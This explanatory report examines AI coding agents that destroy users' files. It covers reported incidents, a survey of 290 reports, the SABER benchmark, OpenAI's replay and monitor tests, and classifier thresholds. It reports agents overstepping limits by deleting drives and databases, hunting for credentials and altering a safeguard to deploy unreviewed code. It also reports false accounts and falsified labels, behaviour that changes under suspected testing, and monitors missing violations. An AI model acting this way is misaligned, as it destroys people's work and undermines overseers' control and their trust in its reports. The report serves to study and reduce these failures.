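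Several accounts describe agents wiping whole Windows drives. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 erased developer Zach Cook's C: drive while running for hours with permission checks switched off. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»*, a Russian report based on posts on X, says that Cook suspected a syntax error in a PowerShell command and recovered about 98 per cent of his data from daily backups. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that auto mode would very probably have blocked the deletion, though nobody seems to have tested the command on auto mode's classifier.

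Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a similar loss, caused by one misplaced backslash in a script for cleaning up temporary Python folders. Windows uses the backslash to separate folders in a path, but some programming languages give it a second meaning, so a small mistake can change where a path ends. The article calls the mistake a typo that anyone could have made. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user had asked Codex only to remove unnecessary files in his project. He noticed the damage when permission errors appeared for some files in AppData, where Windows programs store a user's settings and other data. By then Codex had deleted about 700 gigabytes.

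In some of these cases the agent wrote a program that deleted the files, rather than deleting them directly. dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* describes a script by Codex that compared the files in a company's cloud storage with the references in its database and deleted any file without a reference. Only 34 kilobytes out of 3 terabytes were left, though the company managed to save its data. A script of this kind will delete needed files if they are missing from its list of files to keep. Replacing the agent with a plain program would not have helped here, because a plain program deleted the files.

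### Cases without a settled cause

In some reported cases, it isn't clear that an agent was responsible. In October 2026 the finished edit of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, vanished weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a claim by the newspaper Aftonbladet's unnamed sources that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor". The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage.

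Both versions could be partly true. A person may have given an agent access it should not have had, which TV4 could reasonably call a human failure. The case shows the value of a working backup, but it is weak evidence about AI agents because TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. After lunch he found a message from Claude saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service. The article doesn't give the command or the permission setting, so the cause is unclear. Claude may have gone beyond the task and removed the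 files as clutter, or it may have mistyped a path.

Prompt injection doesn't appear in the public accounts of these deletions. Zhong and colleagues list it as a cause in 21 of the 290 reports they collected, but their examples are leaked secrets and attackers gaining lasting access to a machine.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in early 2026, it wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. An ordinary error or too much initiative is enough to explain each of the cases above. The accounts can't rule out a hidden goal, though, because a model with one could leave the same command in the log as a model that had made a mistake.

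### The agent's own explanation

After PocketOS lost its database, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. According to the reply, the agent had broken its rules by guessing, by not reading Railway's documentation, and by running a destructive action that no one had requested. Crane calls the reply a confession and describes it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

When a model is asked to explain a deletion, it writes its answer from the text of the session, which can include its written reasoning, earlier commands and their results. That text doesn't record the computation that made one command more likely than another. The explanation draws largely on material that an outsider could read in the same log, and it may be a reconstruction even if it is fluent.

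The question and the instructions also influence the reply. The PocketOS confession opens with a quoted rule in capital letters against guessing, followed by a statement that the agent guessed. The agent may well have guessed, but a model with that rule in its instructions and an angry user asking what went wrong would probably give much the same answer if the deletion had another cause. The confession is therefore probably weak evidence that guessing caused the deletion.

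Parts of a confession are still useful, because people can check them. People can use the log to check whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. Crane compared the quoted rules with Cursor's published instructions and those of his own project, and found them consistent. Baude's agent named the files it had deleted and said it had not restored them, so he knew what to look for in Dropbox. But when he complained, it blamed its "own carelessness", which doesn't identify any command, path or setting that someone could correct.

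In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68 per cent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21 per cent recognised the harm and apologised, and 11 per cent gave a false account, such as made-up test results or invented steps for recovering data. The researchers call these false accounts lying, but the reports don't establish that the models intended to deceive.

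Anthropic doesn't let its approval classifier read the agent's messages, partly because an agent can generate persuasive reasons for a bad command. The classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it could read those messages and the tool output. This result is about explanations written before an action, but it is some reason to be cautious about explanations written afterwards.

Investigators could better find the cause by restoring the session to the moment before the deletion and running it many times in a copy of the environment. They could change one thing at a time, such as the rule against guessing or the presence of the token, and count how often the deletion happens again. They would need access to the same model and a complete record of the session, which a user who has just lost a home directory may not have.

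### The survey of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to collect such cases. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, before most of the incidents described above. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

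They counted 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrated attacks. The other 83 described weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage. To label the causes, the researchers first read 100 reports by hand and worked out a set of definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest. One report could have several causes:

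| Where the cause lay | What went wrong | Reports |
|---|---|---:|
| Model | Pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive | 76 |
| Model | Went beyond the scope of the task | 50 |
| Model | Used a tool incorrectly, for example with faulty quotation marks | 27 |
| Model | Ignored or lost an instruction | 56 |
| Model | Followed an injected instruction | 21 |
| Harness | Had a safeguard that failed or did not fit the task | 147 |
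| Harness | Had fixed rules that were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User | Had approved all actions in advance | 80 |
| User | Approved a command whose effects the prompt did not show | 31 |

The second row is close to the category Anthropic calls overeager actions, and the third is close to what it calls honest mistakes. The first row is the largest group of model errors, but it doesn't clearly belong to either category, because an agent that deletes files instead of archiving them may have misread the request or chosen a shortcut. The survey therefore can't show which of Anthropic's causes is the most common.

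Overall, the researchers found a fault in the harness in 218 reports, in the model in 168 and in the user's review in 105. These counts may overstate how often the harness causes actual harm. The reports include the 83 weaknesses, many of which are presumably gaps in a harness that somebody noticed before they did any harm. GitHub is also the natural place to report a fault in a harness, while a user who regrets an instruction may not report it anywhere.

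Of the incidents and attacks, 39 per cent involved deletion, 44 per cent involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, and 17 per cent involved leaked secrets. In 42 per cent, the harm extended outside the project folder. Most users noticed at once, but in 10 per cent of the cases where the researchers could tell when the user noticed, it was only later. Some users have probably never reported a loss on a forum because they haven't opened the folder since it happened.

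Without the number of sessions, neither the survey nor OpenAI's "handful" of deletions gives an error rate. The survey collected 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 37 about Cursor, but these counts can't be used to rank the products because they depend on how many people use each agent, how much work they give it and where they complain.

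## How often general-purpose models take destructive actions

Public reports of accidents can't give an error rate, so researchers either build difficult tasks and count how often a model does damage, or replay real coding sessions with a new model. In the hardest tests, most models do something harmful in more than half of their runs. In replays of ordinary work, a serious violation occurs about once in every 700 to 10,000 turns, where a turn is everything the model does in response to one message. Most of the difference between these results probably comes from the choice of tasks.

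### Tests of deleting and overwriting

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports two tests of whether an agent damages a user's work. In the first, the agent has to complete a coding task without destroying the user's changes. In the second, it has to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving a simulated user's changes alone. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved the user's work during clean-up | Undid its own changes perfectly |
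|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The avoidance score rose from 0.76 to 0.90 across the four models, with a small dip at GPT-5.4. Clean-up was harder, with GPT-5.5 preserving the user's work 57 per cent of the time and undoing its own changes perfectly 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the avoidance test but almost always failed the clean-up test, so a model that seldom overwrites files while programming can still be bad at telling its own work from the user's. Freeing disk space is more like the clean-up test, since the agent has to delete some things and keep others.

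OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a lower avoidance score for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.83) than for GPT-5.5 (0.88). The smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had previously run this test with extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without them, so the missing instructions may explain part of the drop. A stricter score counts only tasks that the model completed correctly without overwriting anything it shouldn't have. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, so on more than half of these tasks they either damaged the user's work or failed to do the job.

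OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, set in workplace software for email, project management and sales. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each has a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9 per cent of cases and Astra in 0.0 per cent. When the models received a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate was 0.0 per cent for Sol, Terra and Luna too. Such instructions evidently can make a destructive action less likely, though Crane is right that they can't enforce anything.

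A model that has no failures in a test may still fail later. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. A model with no failures in 500 tasks might therefore fail in up to about 0.6 per cent of similar tasks.

None of these scores is an everyday error rate, because the testers chose tasks in which damage was likely. To convert a score into an everyday rate, one would need to know how often such situations arise:

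everyday rate = share of ordinary tasks with a similar hazard × failure rate on those tasks

Sol's avoidance score of 0.83 means that it failed on 17 per cent of the test. If one ordinary task in 1,000 contained a similar hazard, Sol would destroy something in about 0.017 per cent of tasks. If one in 20 did, the figure would be 0.85 per cent. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models given the same test under the same conditions than for estimating how often a model destroys something in ordinary use.

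### The SABER benchmark

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from several companies on the same 716 tasks. Each task runs in a sandbox containing a realistic software project with source code, settings and a Git history. The agent's commands actually change the project's files, and the researchers judge each run by its commands and their effects as well as by what the model writes.

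In 289 tasks, a project file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. Another 186 involve no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 241, the request seems reasonable until the agent finds a warning in the project, for example in a code comment or a settings file.

Hu and colleagues found safety violations in 54.7 per cent of runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate was 63.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 84.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the highest. These percentages leave out harmless runs in which the model could not do the task or refused without good reason. With those runs included, Opus 4.6 committed a violation in about 47 per cent of runs, completed the task safely in 31 per cent and refused for a good reason in 8 per cent.

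The average violation rate was only slightly higher when an attacker gave malicious instructions (70.1 per cent) than in tasks with a dangerous shortcut (68.3 per cent). In one shortcut task, the agent could move data safely, but it could also run an operation that could delete a shared cache. Tasks with warnings had the highest rate, at 82.5 per cent. The most common cause of harmful runs was misunderstanding the task, which accounted for 47.7 per cent of them.

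SABER's results don't imply that Opus 4.6 would do damage in half of ordinary tasks, because every SABER task contains a trap, and violations include leaking data, loosening file permissions and recommending something unsafe. Fixed rules detected most violations. A language model judge could add violations but not overturn those found by the rules, so a mistaken rule would raise the rate. In the tasks with warnings, an agent can commit a violation by doing what the user asked, and some users might have accepted the risk. The main results come from a simple harness that the researchers wrote, so they don't show how Claude Code or Codex would perform with their usual checks. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

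On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, Hu and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 0.6 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for GPT-5.4. Yet both models committed violations in about half of their SABER runs. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still carry out a harmless one recklessly.

Greater ability didn't reliably make models safer either. DeepSeek-V3.2 was unable to act or refused unnecessarily in 13.8 per cent of runs, compared with 26.1 per cent for the older DeepSeek-V3, but its violation rate was higher, at 79.6 per cent against 72.4 per cent. A model that can carry out more of a task has more opportunities to cause harm. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters had a violation rate of 73.4 per cent, only about five percentage points below one with 9 billion.

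### Replays of ordinary coding work

To get a rate closer to everyday use, OpenAI replays coding sessions from inside the company. It keeps each conversation up to the final turn, then has each model being compared generate a new final turn. Software simulates the replies of outside services, so the agent can't delete anything real. To check whether the replays are realistic, OpenAI shows another model the original session and the replay and asks which is real. In the comparison for Astra, the judging model picked the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

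A monitoring model then rates each new turn from 0 to 4. Most misaligned behaviour scores low, such as overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success. Level 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as switching off a monitoring system, uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or erasing a user's cloud files without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and none of the published replays produced a confirmed case.

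In the replay for the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the level-3 rate was 0.01 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since published three more comparisons, including one for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra:

| Comparison | Earlier model, level 3 or above | Later model, level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower | Higher |
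| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 0.135% (73 of 54,218 tasks) | 0.063% (34 of 54,218 tasks) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | 0.131% (66 of 50,319 tasks) | 0.083% (42 of 50,319 tasks) |

Figures in the same row come from the same tasks, so they can be compared. If Sol and Astra had the same underlying rate, a split of 73 to 34 would be very unlikely. Figures from different rows are much harder to compare. Sol's 0.135 per cent is more than 13 times GPT-5.5's 0.01 per cent, but OpenAI warns that its severity levels are not directly comparable between system cards. It also used different sets of tasks, and by the time of the Astra comparison it had expanded its categories of misaligned behaviour from 6 to 11.

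Sol also appeared worse than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, with an increase similar in size to the one in the replay. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings was partly responsible.

Level 3 covers much more than deletion, so unrequested deletions probably make up only part of the 0.063 per cent. None of the four examples OpenAI published from Astra's replay was a deletion. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. In the other two, it bypassed an application's access controls to create test users, and gave a recurring agent more permissions than its job required.

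On the other hand, that figure may miss some deletions. OpenAI identifies misalignment by examining the model's written reasoning, which may look sensible even when an agent makes a mistake. For example, an agent that tries to delete a temporary folder but gets the value of `HOME` wrong may show no sign of exceeding its instructions. The level-3 rate therefore doesn't measure how often models delete files, and the actual deletion rate could be higher.

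The monitor can also miss violations. OpenAI tested the version it used for GPT-5.5 on 21 real sessions it had labelled level 3, running the monitor ten times on each. The monitor rated them at level 3 or above 97.6 per cent of the time. On 63 borderline sessions, it did so 69 per cent of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. A new kind of destructive action might therefore be counted as minor in the statistics.

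OpenAI describes these results as evidence about use inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for the public. Its engineers may give clearer instructions and keep better backups than most users. They may also give agents longer and harder jobs, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Because developers usually run language models with some randomness, one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

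Whether tests turn up a harmful action can depend as much on the wording of the task as on the number of runs. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet use. These experiments didn't measure deletion, but they suggest that a model's error rate depends on the prompt.

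Average violation rates can also stay similar while results on individual tasks change. Hu and colleagues reran 100 SABER tasks with three different harnesses and found rates of 70.5, 67.8 and 68.0 per cent, but a model could fail 70 tasks in each of two rounds without failing the same 70. Someone who plans to use an agent for the same clean-up every night needs to know how consistently it handles that job. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of deleting the wrong folder, the agent would probably pass a single trial but would have a 65 per cent chance of making the mistake at least once in ten nights.

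Common measures of ability set a much lower standard of reliability. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A time horizon isn't a measure of safety, because most failures destroy nothing, but even an 80 per cent success rate would be far too low for choosing which files to delete. Misbehaviour can also make ability hard to measure, as the title of Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* indicates.

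### Rare events over many turns

A rate of 0.01 per cent seems negligible for one turn, but a busy company can run thousands of turns in a short time. If every turn carries the same independent risk *p*, then

chance of at least one event in *n* turns = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 0.0001 and *n* at 10,000, the result is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. The average number of events is exactly one, but some sets of 10,000 turns would contain none and others two or more. The same calculation with the published level-3 rates gives:

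| Rate per turn | 100 turns | 1,000 turns | 10,000 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% (GPT-5.5) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.063% (GPT-6 Astra) | 6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 0.135% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 13% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

The rows can't be used to rank the three models, because the rate for GPT-5.5 is based on an earlier version of the severity scale. The rates also cover any level-3 event, not only deletion.

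Errors in different turns are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misunderstands a project at the start of a session may keep acting on that misunderstanding. A company's agents may all share a faulty setting, and a flaw in a model, like the one with `HOME`, may affect everyone who uses it. When errors cluster, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula gives, but each cluster does more damage than a single error. Suppose errors always came in groups of five, with the average rate still at 0.01 per cent. The chance of any error in 10,000 turns would fall from 63 to about 18 per cent, but a company that had one error would have at least five.

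Risk may also increase during a session. OpenAI tested this by giving dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, sequences of related tasks in which what they were allowed to do often changed without announcement. The monitor found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6 per cent of the seven-task sequences and 19.7 per cent of the twelve-task sequences. If each task carried the same independent risk, the rate for the longer sequences would be about 14 per cent. Random variation could explain some of the excess, but the result fits the idea that an agent becomes more likely to lose track of its limits as a session goes on. None of the violations was severe.

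An average also combines users who face very different risks. Someone who asks an agent to explain code runs almost no risk of a deletion, while someone who asks it to clean up a server every week may face a risk well above the average. The average is a poor estimate for either user because it is calculated mostly from other people's work.

### Frequency and cost

The same error rate can be trivial in one folder and unacceptable in another. If an agent makes one wrong deletion in every 10,000 turns in a scratch folder of temporary files, each mistake might waste ten minutes and cost $10. The expected loss is then a tenth of a cent per turn, which few people would slow the agent down to prevent.

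Now suppose that each wrong deletion removes a production database, meaning the live database that a company's customers depend on. In nine cases out of ten, the company restores it at a cost of $5,000, and in the tenth it loses the data permanently, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss from one deletion is

0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $104,500

That comes to an expected loss of $10.45 per turn, more than 10,000 times the figure for the scratch folder. These costs are invented, but any plausible figures would leave a large gap. Halving the model's error rate would reduce the expected loss over 10,000 turns from $104,500 to $52,250. An independent backup that raised the chance of recovery from 90 to 99.9 per cent would reduce it to about $6,000, even if the model did not improve.

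The acceptable error rate therefore depends on what the model is deleting. A model reliable enough to empty a build folder may need to be thousands of times more reliable before the same company should let it delete customer records unchecked.

### Whether better models solve the problem

There is good evidence that training can reduce destructive behaviour. Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol on the same tasks and had a lower rate of destructive actions in workplace software. When OpenAI tested how the models respond to a barrier, such as a message denying access, Sol tried to get around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. This is relevant to deletion because the PocketOS agent, after a problem with its login details, searched for another token instead of stopping. OpenAI built the barrier test after it finished training Astra, so Astra couldn't have learned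 the answers from it.

Progress has not been steady, though. Sol replaced GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's flagship and exceeded users' intentions more often. A company that upgraded in July 2026 would have gotten a more persistent agent, but also a higher risk of unwanted actions. Astra reversed the overall trend, but it was still flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. One model's good safety record therefore doesn't by itself justify giving its successor the same permissions without new tests.

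OpenAI responded to the problems with Sol partly by advising users to supervise its coding work, particularly in long sessions. Transformer objects that inexperienced users probably won't notice the model going too far until it has done the damage, and that the selling point of a capable agent is that it doesn't need supervision. METR viewed OpenAI's reports of cheating and concealment more favourably, as a reassuring sign that the company could detect catastrophic misalignment. Both can be right, because OpenAI found and disclosed the problem, but that would not have helped a user who left Sol alone with the only copy of a project.

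It is also hard to tell how far a model's behaviour in tests carries over to real work. In the replayed coding sessions, OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test will seem safer than it is. But it may instead be more careless with the files because it believes it is in a toy environment, and so seem less safe than it is.

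OpenAI tried to account for this by excluding cases in which either model had written that it might be in a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level-3 flags than Sol, so openly expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does. The evidence that Astra is safer than Sol is stronger than the evidence for any particular error rate in everyday use. Apollo had only three days for its tests and found signs of test awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's runs, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

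## How reliable models trained for one task are

OpenAI's tests and the SABER benchmark measured general-purpose models, so their results can't show whether a model trained for one task would do less damage. The argument that it would has three premises. A model with a fixed set of outputs can't take an action that nobody foresaw. Developers can test a fixed task beforehand on data like the data the model will receive in use. And a model that gives a score with each answer can leave the decision to a person when the score is low.

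Each premise is partly true. A classifier that labels files "obsolete" or "needed" won't search for an access token the way the PocketOS agent did. The premises are weaker for a small language model fine-tuned to write commands, because it has far more possible outputs than a classifier. Even for a classifier, each premise has exceptions that matter when the task is deletion.

### Wrong answers within the permitted set

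A classifier with two labels can still label a thesis obsolete. The fixed set of outputs rules out bizarre actions, but not ordinary mistakes.

A function call, also known as a tool call, can be correctly formed but still wrong. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes small models built on a hobbyist's budget. Software restricted one of them to valid function and input names but let it write any input values. Most of the remaining errors were choosing the wrong function or writing a value in a different format from the expected answer. The path in a deletion is also an input value, so this restriction would allow a call to delete `photos` instead of `photos-old`.

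A model can also act when it should do nothing. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test, includes 240 requests that none of the offered functions can fulfill. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), three models fine-tuned on different data called a function anyway for 17, 11 and 6 of these requests. Asked about traffic laws in Texas, one of them called a function for searching lawsuits. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar substitution when it deleted the wrong virtual machines.

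Very small models are especially hard to train to abstain when no function applies. A 500-million-parameter model in *HobbyLM* did so in only 15.3 per cent of such cases. Adding examples of longer conversations to its training raised this to 90.7 per cent, but the model then abstained almost every time, and its accuracy on simple requests that did require a call fell from 22.7 to 0.7 per cent. General-purpose models have a milder form of this problem. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made some unnecessary tool calls and missed others that were needed.

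### What a threshold can do

Suppose a clean-up program examines 100,000 files, of which 2 per cent are obsolete, and deletes every file its classifier flags. The classifier flags 99 per cent of the obsolete files (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 99.5 per cent of the needed files (its specificity).

Of the 2,000 obsolete files, it deletes 1,980. It also deletes 0.5 per cent of the 98,000 needed files, which is 490. The program therefore makes 2,470 deletions, and about a fifth of them are errors, even though the classifier is right about more than 99 per cent of all files. The needed files outnumber the obsolete ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many wrong deletions. In general, if *b* is the share of files that are obsolete,

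share of deletions that are wrong = (1 − *b*)(1 − specificity) / [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*)(1 − specificity)]

The developer can make the program more cautious by raising the threshold, the score a file must reach before the program deletes it. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two show invented but plausible figures for stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Obsolete files deleted | Needed files deleted | Share of deletions that are wrong |
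|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 99% | 99.5% | 1,980 | 490 | 19.8% |
| Stricter | 90% | 99.95% | 1,800 | 49 | 2.7% |
| Strictest | 70% | 99.99% | 1,400 | 10 | 0.7% |

The strictest setting leaves 600 obsolete files on the disk, where they waste some space until a person looks at them. It still deletes about ten files that the user needs.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *B* be the benefit of deleting an obsolete file, *L* the loss from deleting a needed one, and *q* the probability that a particular file is obsolete. On average, deleting the file is worthwhile only if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which means that

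*q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If the harm of losing a needed file is 1,000 times the benefit of deleting an obsolete one, the program should delete a file only when it is more than 99.9 per cent likely to be obsolete.

By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, supporting a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent at such a strict setting would mean testing about 30,000 files that users need, with none wrongly flagged. This is feasible for a classifier, which can score thousands of files quickly. Running an agent through 30,000 clean-up sessions and checking each result would be far more expensive, so the second premise does give classifiers an advantage.

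Researchers call this kind of abstention selective classification. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of passing ambiguous cases to human experts. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes an earlier method by Geifman and El-Yaniv for choosing a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate among the cases the model accepts. The method counts errors on labelled examples and uses a confidence interval to allow for chance. But the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples.

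Developers can combine the two kinds of model by having the specialised one pass uncertain cases to a general-purpose one instead of a person. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned model sorted written survey answers into topics and passed any answer with a confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. The combination scored 97.5 per cent on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and cost 4.4 per cent as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone. However, GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a threshold that is sensible for survey answers would be reckless for deleting files.

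### Miscalibrated scores and changing data

A threshold of 99.9 per cent works as intended only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 999 of every 1,000 files with that score are obsolete. If only 970 are, then with the values above, deleting all 1,000 would bring a benefit of 970*B* and a loss of 30,000*B*.

Developers can measure calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. They can improve it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration but did not help the classifier choose which cases to abstain from. When a classifier has two labels,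 dividing every raw score by the same number leaves the files in the same order, so a thesis that scored higher than an old installer will still score higher.

Calibration can also fail when the data change. A classifier trained on office documents might learn that files nobody has opened for a year are usually obsolete, a rule that would work badly on a film editor's archive. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* examined this problem with artificial data and with cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the test data moved further from the training data, the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong", and abstaining no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones.

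*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar effect in models that classify satellite images. On clean images, confidence was related to correctness, so models were more accurate when they abstained on the 10 per cent of images they were least sure about. As the researchers degraded the images more severely, this gain shrank to zero. Abstaining even lowered the accuracy of the most overconfident models, because the answers they discarded were right more often than the ones they kept. Neither study involved deleting files, but a file classifier would rely on the same kind of confidence score.

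Even if a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it can be less useful on another machine. If only 0.2 per cent of a user's files are obsolete, instead of 2 per cent, the classifier in the first example would delete 198 obsolete files and 499 needed ones, so about 72 per cent of its deletions would be wrong.

### Comparisons on classification

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fine-tuned models belong to a family with at most a few hundred million parameters. All the models had to choose from the same fixed labels. The scores below are the F1 score averaged over the labels, for the best model of each kind:

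| Task | Labels | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether a film review is positive (IMDB) | 2 | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Whether a short phrase is positive (SST-2) | 2 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 4 | 94.6% | 91.4% |
| Category of an encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 14 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

On the news stories, the best fine-tuned model was wrong 5.4 per cent of the time and the best prompted model 8.6 per cent. On film reviews, the prompted model did better, with an error rate of 3.5 per cent against the fine-tuned model's 5.2 per cent. Classifying a million film reviews cost between $12 and $33 with the fine-tuned models, and between $843 and $2,120 with the general-purpose models.

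These conditions favoured the fine-tuned models, which had trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples from the same collections as the test questions, while the general-purpose models were given a few examples or none. But the tests are old and public, so GPT-4o and Claude may have been trained on some of the questions. Valdes Gonzalez also notes that fine-tuned classifiers have the practical advantage of giving a probability for every label. Commercial general-purpose models often return only the answer, or scores that developers can't compare between versions, which makes it harder to set a reliable threshold.

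General-purpose models did better than fine-tuned models in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper ranks ten systems on identifying the sentiment, topic or genre of texts, using 14 test sets in English and several South Slavic languages. The researchers kept most of the test sets private so that the models could not have trained on them. GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.29 and GPT-4o 2.36, compared with 3.21 for the fine-tuned models, although the general-purpose models had seen no examples.

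The fine-tuned models did best at identifying the genre of South Slavic web pages, but Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues note that those test sets excluded the most difficult pages. In English, where the genre test used a random sample of web pages, the fine-tuned models' average rank across tasks fell to 4.67.

Neither comparison shows that one kind of model is better overall. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the labels follow specific guidelines and the developer has many examples of how to apply them. "Obsolete" could be such a label in a company with clear rules on how long to keep each document. On a home computer, whether a file is obsolete depends on its owner's plans, so a large training set from other people's computers might not help much.

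### Comparisons on function calling

The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* claims that small models often match or surpass larger ones at function calling if other software checks their output against a formal description of each function. The evidence for this depends heavily on whether the model was trained on the functions in the test.

*GenesisFunc* (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on invented conversations that used functions from BFCL. On the BFCL cases its creators wrote, the fine-tuned model made errors 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.1 per cent for GPT-4o. On requests that users had contributed, the three models' error rates were 16.2, 23.2 and 29.5 per cent, respectively.

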